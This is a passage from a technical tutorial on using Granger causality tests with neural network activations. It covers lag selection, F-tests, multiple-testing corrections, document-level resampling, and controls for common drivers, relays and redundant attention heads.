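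The determinant version fails if some coordinates are exact linear combinations of others. For example, an attention head that works in 128 dimensions may write its output into a residual stream of 4,096 coordinates. At most 128 coordinates of that output can vary independently, so both determinants are zero and their ratio is undefined. The researcher can avoid this by recording the head's output before it enters the stream, or by reducing it to 128 coordinates or fewer.

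### Choosing the lag order

Adding lags always reduces the error on the fitting data or leaves it unchanged, so the researcher needs a rule that charges for each extra coefficient. The two usual ones are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

$$\mathrm{AIC} = N \ln|\hat\Sigma| + 2K, \qquad \mathrm{BIC} = N \ln|\hat\Sigma| + K \ln N.$$

Here $N$ is the number of steps, $\hat\Sigma$ is the residual covariance matrix of a joint model that predicts both series from both pasts, and $K$ is its number of coefficients. The researcher fits the joint model with one lag, two lags and so on, and keeps the order with the lowest score. (The version of AIC that Ding and colleagues print has half the usual penalty, so anyone who copies it will tend to choose longer orders.)

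For a pair of single-number activations, each extra lag adds four coefficients. With 1,000 steps, the lag must reduce the first term by more than 8 to lower AIC and by more than about 28 to lower BIC. With a million tokens, the AIC threshold is still 8, and reducing the error by less than a thousandth of one percent is enough. Ding and colleagues found that with very large neural data sets, AIC often kept falling as they raised the order through the whole plausible range, and they suggest using BIC in such cases. Researchers can record even more data from an artificial network, so BIC is probably the better default there.

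In the two-unit example, the correct order for the full model is one, but the restricted model needs more lags. Gutknecht and Barnett (2019) explain in *Sampling distribution for single-regression Granger causality estimators* that the restricted model generally needs infinitely many lags, even if the full model needs only a few. Without access to $x$, the best predictor of $y$ has to estimate the recent values of $x$ from their effects on $y$, and every earlier value of $y$ improves that estimate a little.

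If the models include too little of the target's own history, the restricted model predicts the target less well than it should, and the link looks too large. In the example the error is small. The link's size is 0.223 with none of the target's own lags in either model, 0.1846 with one, 0.1841 with two, and 0.1840 with the whole past.

The error is much larger when the source changes slowly and the target has no memory of its own. If the weight of $x$ on its own past is 0.95 instead of 0.5, and the weight of $y$ on its own past is 0 instead of 0.6, the correct size is 0.359. A test with one lag of $y$'s own past gives 0.543, and a test with five gives 0.365. These figures assume unlimited data, so collecting more would not correct them. This case is realistic on the token axis, where many activations follow slow changes in the text.

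Including too few lags of $y$ can also produce a link where none exists. Suppose $y_t = 0.5\,y_{t-2} + u_t$ and $x_t = y_{t-1} + w_t$, where $w_t$ is independent noise of variance 1. Here $x$ is a noisy copy of $y$ from one step earlier, so the only influence runs from $y$ to $x$. With one lag in each model, the restricted model cannot use $y_{t-2}$, but $x_{t-1}$ gives the full model a noisy version of it, and the test finds a link from $x$ to $y$ of size 0.154. With two lags, the link vanishes. Elvira (2026) explains in *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems* that omitting lags biases the remaining coefficients, which can create false links, and that a real influence spread over many lags can go undetected.

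Using too many lags inflates the estimated size of the link, because least squares fits chance patterns in the source's past even when that past doesn't help predict the target. In large samples with no link, the average estimate is roughly $p\,n_x n_y / N$, where $n_x$ and $n_y$ are the numbers of dimensions in the source and target. This average is only 0.005 for two single-number activations with five lags and 1,000 steps. For two heads with 64 dimensions each, five lags and 100,000 tokens, it is 0.205, which is larger than the real link in the two-unit example.

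Barrett and colleagues' general formula allows the number of target lags to differ from the number of source lags. A sensible choice for a network is therefore a long target history in both models and a shorter source history in the full one, since extra target lags add few coefficients when the target is a single number.

### Checking the fit

After choosing the order, the researcher should check that each model's residuals are uncorrelated over time. If a residual helps predict the next one, the model has left out something predictable. Ding and colleagues make this check the final step of fitting.

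The check detects serious errors more easily than small ones. In the two-unit example, the restricted model with one lag leaves residuals with a correlation of only 0.014 from one step to the next. This correlation hardly affects the result, and a researcher would need about 20,000 steps to distinguish it from zero. In the version with the slow source, the correlation is −0.19, which is easy to detect in a recording of a few hundred steps.

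The joint model should also be stable, meaning that the effect of a disturbance dies away. For a model with one lag, the researcher arranges the coefficients in a matrix and finds its eigenvalues, the factors by which certain combinations of the series grow or shrink at each step. The largest of them in absolute value, the spectral radius, must be below 1. In the example the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

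and its eigenvalues are 0.5 and 0.6, so the model is stable. With more lags, the researcher combines the coefficient matrices into one larger matrix and applies the same rule. A radius close to or above 1 suggests that the activations drift over the course of a text, and the researcher should deal with the drift before interpreting any link.

The most direct check is to compare the two models on held-out data, as Granger recommended. Each text should go entirely into either the fitting set or the held-out set, because nearby tokens in the same text are too similar to count as new data. In the example, the size on held-out data would still be close to 0.185. If there were no link, the full model would usually do slightly worse than the restricted one, because the extra coefficients it had fitted to chance patterns would add error, and the size would be slightly negative on average.

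If the held-out error shows that the full model overfits, the researcher can shorten it or shrink its coefficients. Parra and colleagues shrink the coefficients with an L2 penalty, which adds their squares to the quantity that the fit minimises. Because the penalty biases the test statistic, they also had to derive a correction for it. With such a penalty, the size may be negative even on the fitting data.

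### Estimating the size from a single model

The researcher can fit only the joint model and calculate the restricted model's residual variance from it, because the joint model's coefficients and noise variances fully determine how well $y$'s past alone could predict $y$. This avoids having to choose an order for the restricted model.

For the two-unit system, Barnett and Seth (2015) give an exact formula in *Granger causality for state space models*. If $s$ is the weight of $x$ on its own past and $a$ is the weight from $x$ to $y$, then

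$$\sigma^2_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta + \sqrt{\Delta^2 - 4s^2}\right), \qquad \Delta = 1 + s^2 + a^2.$$

With $s = 0.5$ and $a = 0.4$, $\Delta$ is 1.41, the restricted variance is 1.2020 and the size is 0.1840. The weight of $y$ on its own past does not appear in the formula because both models include $y$'s past and can account for its contribution exactly. Gutknecht and Barnett extend the formula to pairs with feedback and correlated noise.

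Larger systems need a numerical method. One option is a state-space model, which treats the recorded series as readings of a hidden state that changes from step to step. Removing the source's readings leaves the hidden state in place, so the restricted model is also a finite state-space model, and its prediction error follows from a standard matrix equation. *Dissecting Spectral Granger Causality through Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) uses state-space models to avoid cutting off the restricted model's infinite history.

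State-space models also help when the joint model needs many lags. In *Solved problems and remaining challenges for Granger causality analysis in neuroscience*, Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2017) note that this commonly happens when researchers record only a subset of the series in a larger system. A recording of any two transformer heads is such a subset. To test the state-space approach, Barnett and Seth simulated 10,000 recordings of 1,000 steps each, filtered so that a short autoregressive model describes them poorly. The state-space estimates had less bias than the autoregressive ones and detected real links more often.

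Measurement noise is another common reason to use state-space models, but it is a weaker reason for networks because researchers can record activations exactly. In Elvira's simulation of five series connected in a chain, the ordinary test found every link in noise-free recordings of 500 steps but only 38% of them at the highest noise level. A poor summary of a vector activation could have a similar effect because it mixes the relevant signal with irrelevant ones.

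The 2017 paper was a reply to Stokes and Purdon, who had argued that Granger estimates can be badly biased or highly variable. Barnett and colleagues agreed that fitting the two models separately causes these problems, but argued that single-model methods, including the one in their own software, had solved them. They compared the two approaches on a simulated three-node system, using 10,000 series at each length and the correct lag order. The single fit gave substantially less bias and variance, except in long series, where both were low for either method. A researcher who can record a million steps and include a long stretch of the target's own past therefore gains less from the single fit than a neuroscientist with a few hundred steps.

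The single-model estimate also makes significance harder to judge. Gutknecht and Barnett showed that when there is no link, the estimate's distribution depends on the system's true coefficients, so the standard chi-squared threshold for comparing two separately fitted models does not apply. Their replacement test estimates this distribution from the fitted model after setting the source's coefficients to zero.

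## Running the F-test across many pairs

Since the full model nearly always fits a little better than the restricted one, even with a useless source, the F-test compares the improvement with what chance alone would produce. Its null hypothesis is that every coefficient on the source's past is zero:

$$H_0: a_1 = a_2 = \dots = a_p = 0.$$

Korfiatis (2026), in *grangersearch*, describes software that tests every pair in a set of series, and gives the statistic in its usual form:

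$$F = \frac{(\mathrm{RSS}_r - \mathrm{RSS}_f)/p}{\mathrm{RSS}_f/(n - 2p - 1)}.$$

$\mathrm{RSS}_r$ and $\mathrm{RSS}_f$ are the sums of squared residuals of the restricted and full models, $n$ is the number of usable observations and $p$ is the lag order.

The numerator is the drop in the sum of squared residuals per added coefficient, where the full model adds $p$ coefficients. The denominator estimates the noise variance. The full model has $2p + 1$ coefficients: $p$ for the target's past, $p$ for the source's past and one constant. Each coefficient lets the model fit a little of the noise, which makes the residuals too small, and dividing by $n - 2p - 1$ instead of $n$ corrects for this. If the source's past doesn't help predict the target, each added coefficient still lowers the sum of squares by about one noise variance on average, so F averages about 1.

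With five lags, a text of 1,000 tokens gives 995 usable observations. If the model includes a lag-zero term, it has one more source coefficient, so the numerator of the F-statistic is divided by $p + 1$ and the denominator by $n - 2p - 2$.

In the two-unit example, the residual variances were 1.203 and 1. With 200 observations and one lag,

$$F \approx \frac{0.203}{1/197} \approx 40.$$

If there were no link, F would exceed 3.9 in 5% of recordings. The p-value is the probability of an F at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. For an F of 40, it is below one in a hundred million.

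These probabilities come from the F distribution, which is exact if the noise is normal, has constant variance and is independent from step to step, and if the predictors are fixed in advance. An autoregression always violates the last condition because its predictors include the target's own past, so the F distribution is an approximation that improves as $n$ grows. A large sample also makes it less important that the noise is normal, but it doesn't correct for noise that is correlated or whose variance depends on the predictors.

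In large samples, researchers can use a chi-squared test instead. Parra and colleagues multiply the link's size by the number of observations,

$$D = n \ln\frac{\hat\sigma^2_r}{\hat\sigma^2_f},$$

and compare the result with a chi-squared distribution with $p$ degrees of freedom. In the example, $D$ is about 37 and the 5% threshold is 3.84. They checked the method on 1,000 simulated recordings of 1,000 steps, from systems of 6 and 60 series in which they had set two connections to zero. The test reported each missing connection about 5% of the time, as it should. The simulated noise was normal and independent, so the check supports the formula only where its assumptions hold.

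### Significance and size

A p-value cannot measure the strength of a link, because $D$ grows in proportion to the length of the recording. With one lag and 200 observations, the source's past has to remove about 2% of the error variance to pass the 5% threshold. With a million tokens, 0.0004% is enough. At that sample size, almost any two heads that respond to the same text will probably pass.

Short recordings, by contrast, can miss real links. If a source truly removes 1% of the error variance, a test on 200 observations will detect it only about 29% of the time, so a null result is weak evidence that the link is absent.

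In *Neural self-organization during episodic encoding*, Pable, Pham and colleagues (2026) used electroencephalography (EEG) to record 15 people who were resting or memorising words and shapes. They reduced the recordings to four brain networks and used Granger causality as a baseline for their own recurrent model. They misread F as the strength of each dependence. From the task-positive network to the default mode network, for example, F was 425.4 during the task and 413.7 at rest.

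But the task recording lasted six minutes and the resting recording lasted five. If both tests used the whole recording and the same number of lags, a link of constant size would have had an F about 20% higher during the task. The reported F was only 3% higher, so the link would have been weaker during the task. It may also be small in absolute terms. The equipment took 1,000 samples a second, and with that many observations an F of 425 means the source's past removed about 0.1% of the error variance if the model had one lag, or 1.2% if it had ten.

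Researchers should therefore report the link's size, an interval for that size and the improvement on held-out data beside every p-value. In the two-unit example with 200 observations, the estimated weight from $x$ to $y$ has a standard error of 0.063, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.28 to 0.52. This gives a link size between roughly 0.09 and 0.30. The link almost certainly exists, but the upper end of that range is about three times the lower end.

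An interval also makes a null result more useful. If the whole interval lies below 0.1% of the error variance, the researcher can rule out any meaningful linear dependence at the lags tested, which they could not do from a p-value above 5% alone.

### Testing thousands of pairs

The language model GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. There are 66 ways to choose an earlier and a later layer, and each choice gives 144 pairs of heads, for a total of 9,504 pairs. If no link existed anywhere, about 475 of them would still pass the F-test at the 5% significance level.

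The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For GPT-2 small, a link's p-value would have to fall below 0.0000053, which raises the one-lag threshold for F from 3.84 to about 20.7. This limits the chance of even one false link to 5%. But with a million tokens, a source that removes 0.002% of the error variance passes, so the correction does little to exclude trivial links.

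A researcher mapping a whole network may accept a few false links if they make up a small share of the reported ones. The expected value of this share is called the false discovery rate. It can be far higher than the false-positive rate, which is the share of unconnected pairs that pass the test. Sylvester, Thornton and colleagues, in *Lag Order Selection for Granger Causality Estimation*, simulated sets of 24 sources and 18 targets in which 72 of the 432 pairs were truly connected. One of their tests found nearly all 72 real links but also reported about 19% of the 360 unconnected pairs, or about 69 false links. Almost half of the reported links were therefore false.

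The usual way to control the false discovery rate is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The researcher sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, chooses an acceptable rate $q$, and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k\,q}{m},$$

where $p_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest p-value. The $k$ pairs with the smallest p-values are the reported links.

If every pair with a p-value below a cutoff $c$ passes, chance produces at most about $mc$ false links. When $k$ pairs pass, the false share is therefore at most about $mc/k$, and the rule keeps this below $q$. Suppose the 600th smallest p-value in GPT-2 small is 0.003. The limit for $k = 600$ at $q = 5\%$ is 0.0032, so all 600 pairs pass, and about 30 of them are likely to be false.

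Korfiatis recommends such corrections for large searches but does not apply one to the paper's example, which uses quarterly Canadian data on employment, productivity, real wages and unemployment. These four series make 12 directed pairs, four of which passed at 5%. The table compares the p-values of those four with the Benjamini-Hochberg limits.

| Link | p-value | Limit at $q = 5\%$, $m = 12$ |
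|---|---|---|
| Employment → unemployment | 0.000003 | 0.0042 |
| Productivity → real wages | 0.0003 | 0.0083 |
| Employment → productivity | 0.0127 | 0.0125 |
| Real wages → unemployment | 0.0387 | 0.0167 |

Only the top two links remain significant, and the Bonferroni correction keeps the same two. Korfiatis read the four links as a plausible causal chain in the labour market, but the links that would connect employment to productivity and wages to unemployment are not significant after correction.

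The number $m$ must count every test the researcher ran. By default, the software lists only significant pairs, so someone who corrected just the four listed p-values would set $m$ to 4 and keep them all. The same mistake is easy to make with a network, for instance by testing every head and then correcting only for the heads that looked interesting.

#### Tests that depend on each other

The 9,504 tests in GPT-2 small are not independent, because they reuse the same 144 series. An unusual stretch of activations in one head can affect every test that includes that head. The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee covers independent tests and some forms of positive dependence, in which a small p-value in one test tends to come with small p-values in others. Nobody has shown that tests between attention heads meet that condition.

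The Benjamini-Yekutieli variant holds under any dependence. It divides $q$ by

$$c_m = 1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1m,$$

which is about 9.7 for 9,504 tests. The limit for 600 links falls from 0.0032 to 0.00032, and the corresponding one-lag threshold for F rises from about 8.7 to 12.9. For a neuroscientist with a short recording, this could mean losing many real links. It costs much less with a network, since a researcher can run it on more text until any link worth reporting clears the higher threshold.

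These corrections address just the false positives that arise by chance. None of them will remove a link that appears only because two heads respond to the same word at different delays.

### Choosing the lag by its p-value

Pable and colleagues tested each pair of brain networks at every lag order from 1 to 10 and kept the order with the smallest p-value. Korfiatis's software does the same when the user enters a range of lags. This practice, sometimes called lag shopping, gives each pair several chances to pass. If the ten tests were independent, an unconnected pair would pass at least one at the 5% level with probability $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%.

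The true rate is lower, because a model with five lags contains all the predictors of a model with four, so their p-values tend to be similar. But it is still too high. When the source has no memory and the recording is long, choosing between one lag and two raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 7.5%, and every further lag raises it again.

Lag shopping probably doesn't explain the main Granger results in the EEG study. The study reports F-statistics between 134 and 471 for three major links, far above what choosing among ten lags could produce by chance. Lag shopping matters more for links near the significance threshold, which a correction for multiple testing is meant to filter out. Applying Benjamini-Hochberg across pairs afterwards wouldn't fix the problem, because lag shopping would already have made the p-values too small.

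Pable and colleagues then averaged the F-statistics across the 15 participants and tested them with one-sample t-tests. They don't give the comparison value for these tests, but they used zero for their own model. F is never negative and averages about 1 when there is no link, so a t-test against zero would usually find a significant result even in unconnected data. A better comparison value is the average F from shuffled recordings.

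Sylvester and colleagues defend choosing the lag with the smallest p-value to estimate the delay between two series. They argue that this needs no correction for multiple tests, because a correction would not change which p-value is smallest. That is true for estimating a delay, and the method did well in their simulations. Among truly connected pairs at the highest noise level, its average error was 2.2 steps, compared with 9.7 for AIC and 12.6 for BIC. But the argument does not justify using the same p-value as evidence that the link exists, and they concede that the method offers no well-founded control of false positives.

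Their alternative fixes the number of target lags and removes source lags one at a time, starting from the longest, until removing one significantly worsens the fit. With up to 21 tests at a 1% threshold, the expected false-positive rate is $1 - 0.99^{21}$, or 19%, which is close to what they observed. The researcher can at least calculate this rate in advance and lower it to 5% by using a threshold of about 0.24% for each test.

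Choosing the lag by AIC or BIC is safer, because these criteria don't select for the most significant link, but it can still lead to false links. Bruns and Stern simulated the whole testing process, including p-hacking (selecting results for their significance), in *Lag length selection and p-hacking in Granger causality testing*. When there were few data relative to the number of coefficients, information criteria tended to choose too many lags, and the overfitted models tended to produce false links. This problem can affect a regression that uses a few hundred prompts and many dimensions, but it is unlikely to affect one on a million tokens with a few lags.

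With a network, the simplest remedy is to choose the lag order on one set of documents and run the test on another. If there is too little data to split, a researcher can multiply the smallest p-value by the number of lags tried. A third safe option is to report only links that pass at every lag order in a range, as the link from employment to unemployment does at orders 1 to 8. This stricter rule misses a source that acts only after a delay. If the source acts at lag 4, models with three lags may show nothing.

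### When activations violate the assumptions

The standard F-test treats a million tokens as a million independent observations. Tokens from the same document share a topic, a language and a style, so the number of independent observations is smaller. Suppose A's past predicts a higher output from B in computer code and a lower one in poetry, and the two effects cancel across the whole collection. The true coefficient is then zero, but any particular sample will contain slightly too much code or too much poetry, and the test will count each surplus token as independent evidence of a link.

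A small correlation can cause a large error. What matters is how far the chance contributions to the source's coefficient agree within a document. Each contribution is the target's residual multiplied by the part of the source's past that the other predictors do not explain. If documents have $L$ tokens and these products have an average correlation of $\rho$ within a document, the variance of the estimated coefficient grows by a factor of

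$$1 + (L - 1)\rho.$$

With 1,000 tokens per document and a correlation of 0.005, the factor is 6. A one-lag F-test at the 5% threshold would then give a false positive for about 42% of unconnected pairs. Adding more documents doesn't reduce this percentage.

#### Robust errors

One solution is to keep the least-squares coefficients and change the estimate of their uncertainty. If $Z_d$ contains the full model's predictors in document $d$ and $e_d$ contains its residuals there, the document-clustered covariance of the coefficients is

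$$\hat V = (Z^\top Z)^{-1}\left(\sum_d Z_d^\top e_d\, e_d^\top Z_d\right)(Z^\top Z)^{-1}.$$

The formula adds up the contributions within each document before squaring them. A thousand small errors in the same direction therefore count as one large error, and errors in opposite directions cancel. The researcher takes the part of $\hat V$ that belongs to the source's coefficients, $\hat V_a$, and replaces F with

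$$W = \hat a^\top \hat V_a^{-1} \hat a,$$

where $\hat a$ lists those coefficients. Without a link, $W$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $p$ degrees of freedom if there are many documents. Ten very long documents are too few, however many tokens they contain.

A simpler version treats each step as its own cluster. It allows the noise to vary in size but still assumes that errors at different steps are unrelated. This suits a recurrent network that receives fresh noise at every update better than it suits a transformer processing text.

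#### Shuffling documents or blocks

A permutation test builds the null distribution of F from the data instead of using the theoretical one. The researcher breaks the connection between source and target, recalculates F, and repeats this many times to see how large F becomes by chance. Shuffling individual tokens would be a mistake because it would also destroy the slow changes within each series that make chance correlations common.

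Ding and colleagues shuffled whole trials in their monkey recordings independently at each recording site, which paired the signal from one site in one trial with the signal from another site in a different trial. Each signal kept its own history. In a transformer, documents can serve as trials, so the researcher pairs head B's activations on one text with head A's activations on another text of the same length.

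For a single long recording of a recurrent network, the researcher can cut the source's series into blocks much longer than its memory and shuffle the blocks. Parra and colleagues suggest the simpler option of shifting one series by a random amount and wrapping its end round to the beginning. Shifting is less suitable for text. If two heads both drift upwards from the first token to the last, a shift moves their drifts out of step, so the shared drift in the original data looks like a link. Shuffling whole documents keeps token 20 paired with token 20, so the shuffled data contain the same drift and the threshold allows for it.

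Testing many pairs with a Bonferroni correction requires many permutations. With 500 permutations, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.002, and reaching the threshold for GPT-2 small would take about 190,000. Ding and colleagues had a similar problem because they tested many frequencies, so they recorded only the largest value across all frequencies in each of 500 permutations and set their threshold at the level that 1% of these maxima exceeded. For attention heads, a researcher would record the largest F among all 9,504 pairs in each permutation. This controls the chance of finding any false link. It also accounts for dependence between the tests, because each permutation uses the same series for a head in all of its pairs.

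The same approach can correct for searching over lags. A researcher who tests lags 1 to 10 in the real data and keeps the smallest p-value can repeat that search on every shuffled data set and compare the real minimum with the shuffled minima.

Shuffling removes every association between the two heads, but the null hypothesis is only that A's past does not improve the prediction of B once B's past is in the model. Other associations can exist under that null hypothesis if B drives A or if both heads respond to the same text, so the permutation p-value is approximate in those cases.

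#### Resampling documents for an interval

To get a 95% interval for a link's size, the researcher draws documents at random with replacement until the new sample has as many documents as the original. They refit both models on this sample and calculate the link's size, then repeat the process with a new draw each time, perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Because each document is drawn as a whole, the interval reflects the correlation between tokens in the same document.

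The effect size on the fitting data can't be negative, so an interval built from it will lie above zero even for an unconnected pair. The held-out effect size can be negative, so it avoids this problem. The researcher can fit the models once, calculate the improvement separately for each held-out document and resample those values. The resulting interval reflects uncertainty from the choice of held-out documents, but not from the choice of fitting documents.

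#### Activations that wander

Some series wander without returning to a fixed average, as a recurrent unit may if it keeps summing its input. Standard thresholds can then be wrong even when the noise is independent. A long-established remedy is to include more lags than the test needs and leave their coefficients out of the null hypothesis. With one extra lag, the researcher fits $p + 1$ lags and tests only the first $p$ source coefficients. Hecq, Margaritella and Smeekes (2023), in *Inference in Non-stationary High-Dimensional VARs*, extended this method to systems with many variables and proved that only the variables under test need the extra lags. The method is designed for series that become stationary after the researcher takes differences between successive steps one or more times. It does not correct for dependence between tokens from the same document, so a researcher working with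 text still needs to cluster or resample by document.

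## Controlling for shared inputs, relays and duplicate signals

When two heads respond to the same word at different delays, a Granger test can find a false link between them, and collecting more data only makes that link more significant. To remove it, the researcher has to include the shared input in the regressions.

### Conditional Granger causality

Conditional Granger causality makes the usual comparison with the past of a further series, $z$, in both models:

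$$\text{restricted:}\quad y_t = c + \sum_{k=1}^{p} b_k\, y_{t-k} + \sum_{k=1}^{r} d_k\, z_{t-k} + \varepsilon_t$$

$$\text{full:}\quad y_t = c' + \sum_{k=1}^{p} b'_k\, y_{t-k} + \sum_{k=1}^{r} d'_k\, z_{t-k} + \sum_{k=1}^{p} a_k\, x_{t-k} + \varepsilon'_t$$

The series $z$ is the control, and $r$ is its number of lags. The size of the link is again the logarithm of the ratio of the residual variances, now written $F_{x \to y \mid z}$. If there are several controls, each gets its own sum in both models. The F-test works as before, except that $q$ controls with $r$ lags each reduce the denominator's degrees of freedom to $n - 2p - qr - 1$.

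In *Frequency decomposition of conditional Granger causality*, Chen, Bressler and Ding trace the idea to a 1980 paper in which Granger called a source that passes such a test a "prima facie cause". The term is suitably cautious, since controlling for another variable could still remove the link.

### A common driver

Suppose $z$ is white noise with variance 1, meaning that its values are independent from step to step. Two heads respond to it, one a step later than the other:

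$$x_t = z_{t-1} + e_t, \qquad y_t = z_{t-2} + u_t.$$

The noise terms $e_t$ and $u_t$ are independent and have variance 0.25. Neither head influences the other.

The variance of $y$ is 1.25. Its own past is useless for prediction, because $y_{t-1}$ contains $z_{t-3}$ and $y_t$ contains $z_{t-2}$. But $x_{t-1}$ equals $z_{t-2} + e_{t-1}$, so it contains exactly the value of $z$ that is about to reach $y$. The best coefficient on $x_{t-1}$ is $1/1.25 = 0.8$, and the residual variance falls to

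$$1.25 - \frac{1^2}{1.25} = 0.45.$$

The link has a size of $\ln(1.25/0.45) = 1.02$, and with 200 observations F is about 350. The real connection in the earlier two-unit example had a size of only 0.185 and an F of 40.

With two lags of $z$ in both models, the restricted model can use $z_{t-2}$. Its residual variance is 0.25, the variance of the noise $u_t$. Adding $x_{t-1}$ doesn't reduce it further, so the link disappears. With only one lag of $z$, the link keeps its full size of 1.02, because $z_{t-1}$ has not reached $y$ yet and contains no information about $y_t$. A control therefore needs enough lags to cover its longest delay to the target, even if the source needs only one.

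An imprecise control also leaves part of the link. If the researcher can record only a noisy copy of $z$, again with noise variance 0.25, controlling for two lags of the copy gives residual variances of 0.45 and 0.361. The size falls to 0.22, but F is still about 48. A researcher who reduces a vector activation to one or two principal components may end up with a similarly imprecise control.

The false link runs only from $x$ to $y$. The past of $y$ doesn't help predict $x$, because every value of $z$ reaches $x$ first. Finding a link in only one direction therefore doesn't rule out a common driver.

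### A relay

Now suppose that $x$ does influence $y$, but only through a third component, $m$:

$$m_t = x_{t-1} + e_t, \qquad y_t = m_{t-1} + u_t,$$

where $x$ is white noise with variance 1 and the other variances are as before. It takes two steps for $x$ to reach $y$. With two lags of $x$, the ordinary test reduces the residual variance of $y$ from 1.5 to 0.5, for a size of 1.10. Once both models include $m_{t-1}$, the residual variance is 0.25 with or without $x$, and the link disappears. Ding and colleagues describe this as the purpose of the conditional test, since it separates a direct influence from one that a recorded third series fully passes on.

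Chen and colleagues simulated a common driver and a relay and found essentially the same pairwise results for both. The earliest series appears to drive the two later ones, and the middle series appears to drive the last. Conditional tests of all the pairs can distinguish the two systems, because the link from the middle series to the last disappears for a common driver, while the link from the first to the last disappears for a relay. Krumin and Shoham (2010), in *Multivariate Autoregressive Modeling and Granger Causality Analysis of Multiple Spike Trains*, got the same improvement from three-way tests on simulated spiking neurons.

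The conditional test of $x$ and $y$ cannot by itself distinguish a relay from a common driver, because it gives zero in both systems. Overwriting $x$ would change $y$ in the relay but not under the common driver. A researcher looking for a direct connection would therefore include possible relays, and one looking for any influence, direct or indirect, would leave them out.

### Duplicate signals

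Suppose two heads, $x_1$ and $x_2$, output exactly the same signal with variance 1, and the target uses both:

$$y_t = 0.5\,x_{1,t-1} + 0.5\,x_{2,t-1} + u_t.$$

If the noise variance is 0.25, either head alone reduces the residual variance from 1.25 to 0.25, giving a size of 1.61. But when one head is already in the restricted model, the other adds nothing, so both conditional sizes are zero. A researcher who tests each head while controlling for the other would conclude that neither matters. A joint test, which adds both heads to the full model at once, gives a size of 1.61.

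Real heads are unlikely to be exact copies, but a small difference between them doesn't help much. If each head adds independent noise with variance 0.01 to the shared signal, the size for one head given the other is only 0.02. Barrett and colleagues give a general formula for how the sizes add up:

$$F_{(x_1, x_2) \to y} = F_{x_1 \to y} + F_{x_2 \to y \mid x_1}.$$

In the noisy version, this is $1.61 = 1.59 + 0.02$. Whichever head comes first accounts for nearly all of the total, so the individual terms cannot show how much the target depends on each head.

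*Redundant variables and Granger causality* (2009) noted that the standard multivariate analysis underestimates influences when variables are redundant. *Synergy and redundancy in the Granger causal analysis of dynamical networks* (Stramaglia, Cortes and Marinazzo, 2014) shows that the underestimation grows with the number of redundant copies of a signal. In its example, a hidden source drives many series with a delay of one step and a target with a delay of two. With the noise variance used above, the link from one series to the target has a size of 1.02 when the models include no other copies, 0.22 with one other copy, and 0.01 with nine.

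Stramaglia and colleagues regard the vanishing link as a failure of full conditioning, because every copy carries information about the target's future. But if the question is which components influence the target, zero is the correct result in this example, since none of the copies does. In another of their simulations, four nearly synchronised series drive a fifth, and the fully conditioned test fails to detect this influence.

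#### How common duplication is among attention heads

*Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that transformers contain a lot of duplication. At each token, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value. The head compares the current token's query with the keys at earlier tokens, which determines where it attends, and then copies information from the values there. The study tested how well a linear regression could reconstruct these vectors from the corresponding vectors in other heads.

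Their main analysis covered Llama-3.1 8B, Falcon3-10B and OLMo-2-7B. They ran each model on 150 passages from C4, a collection of web text, for a total of about 30,000 tokens per model. For each target head, they used ordinary least squares to predict its vector from the vector of each other head in the same or a lower layer at the same token. They then combined the best predictors for each target in a single regression.

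In Llama-3.1 8B, three other heads explained 71% of the variance in a head's keys on average ($R^2 = 0.71$), and five explained 76%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the median with five heads was about 85%. In an untrained version of the model, a single head explained less than 5% on average, so the duplication develops during training. The paper is inconsistent about the median $R^2$ for a single head in the trained model, giving 0.57 in one place and about 0.50 in another.

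However, a head builds its output from values, not keys, and values appear to be less redundant. Replacing half the keys in Llama with reconstructions lowered average accuracy on a group of mathematics tests by 2.0 percentage points, from 36.8%. Replacing half the values lowered it by 4.3 points. Head outputs may therefore duplicate one another less than keys do.

The heads in this experiment are predictable from each other because they read the same residual stream through similar weights, which makes the stream a common driver. Their predictability does not show that they influence each other. In OLMo-2, the best predictor of most heads was another head in the same layer, which cannot affect them at the same token. The experiment was also not a Granger test, because it used no lags, left out each head's own history, and did not compare restricted and full models or run an F-test.

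Duplicate signals also make a conditional test less precise. If the controls explain 76% of the variance in a source's past, only 24% is left for estimating its coefficient. The variance of that estimate is then about $1/0.24 = 4.2$ times what it would be if the controls were unrelated to the source's past, so the test needs roughly four times as much data for the same precision.

### Controls that reveal a link or create one

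Adding a control can also make a link appear. Suppose head $x$ outputs a small signal with variance 1 plus a large signal with variance 9, head $w$ outputs the large signal alone, and the target depends on the difference:

$$y_t = x_{t-1} - w_{t-1} + u_t.$$

If the noise variance is again 0.25, $x$ tested alone has a link of size 0.08 and $w$ tested alone has none. The large signal hides the part of $x$ that reaches the target. Controlling for the other head raises the sizes to 1.61 for $x$ and 1.53 for $w$. Both influences are real, but the pairwise tests barely detected the first and missed the second.

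Stramaglia and colleagues report a possible case of this in electrical recordings from the brain of a patient with epilepsy in the ten seconds before a seizure. Two neighbouring contacts on one electrode showed no links to the electrodes on the cortex in pairwise tests, but appeared to drive them once the models included every other contact. They suggest that the seizure began near these two contacts. However, with 76 contacts and five lags, each full model had 380 lag coefficients to fit from only about 4,000 time steps, and all the data came from one patient.

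Parra and colleagues point out that a control can also create a false link if it is a collider, meaning a variable that two others both influence. Suppose $x$ and $v$ are independent signals with variance 1, the control is their sum, and the target is $v$ plus independent noise of variance 0.25. Once the sum is included, $x$ helps predict the target, because subtracting $x$ from the sum leaves $v$. Adding $x$ reduces the residual variance from 0.75 to 0.25, which gives a link of size 1.10, although $x$ has no influence on the target and no pairwise link to it.

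A transformer's residual stream is a sum of component outputs, so a single coordinate may combine the source's output with that of an unrelated head. Suppose the target uses that head but not the source. If the researcher controls for the coordinate but not for the head's output, the test can show a false link from the source to the target.

### Conditioning on the whole residual stream

Mechanistic Validity warns that common inputs from the residual stream can confound a Granger test between heads. But on the depth axis, controlling for the whole stream removes every link, real or false.

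Let $Z^l$ be the stream after layer $l$ at every position up to the target's. The next layer takes all its input from $Z^l$ and its weights are fixed, so

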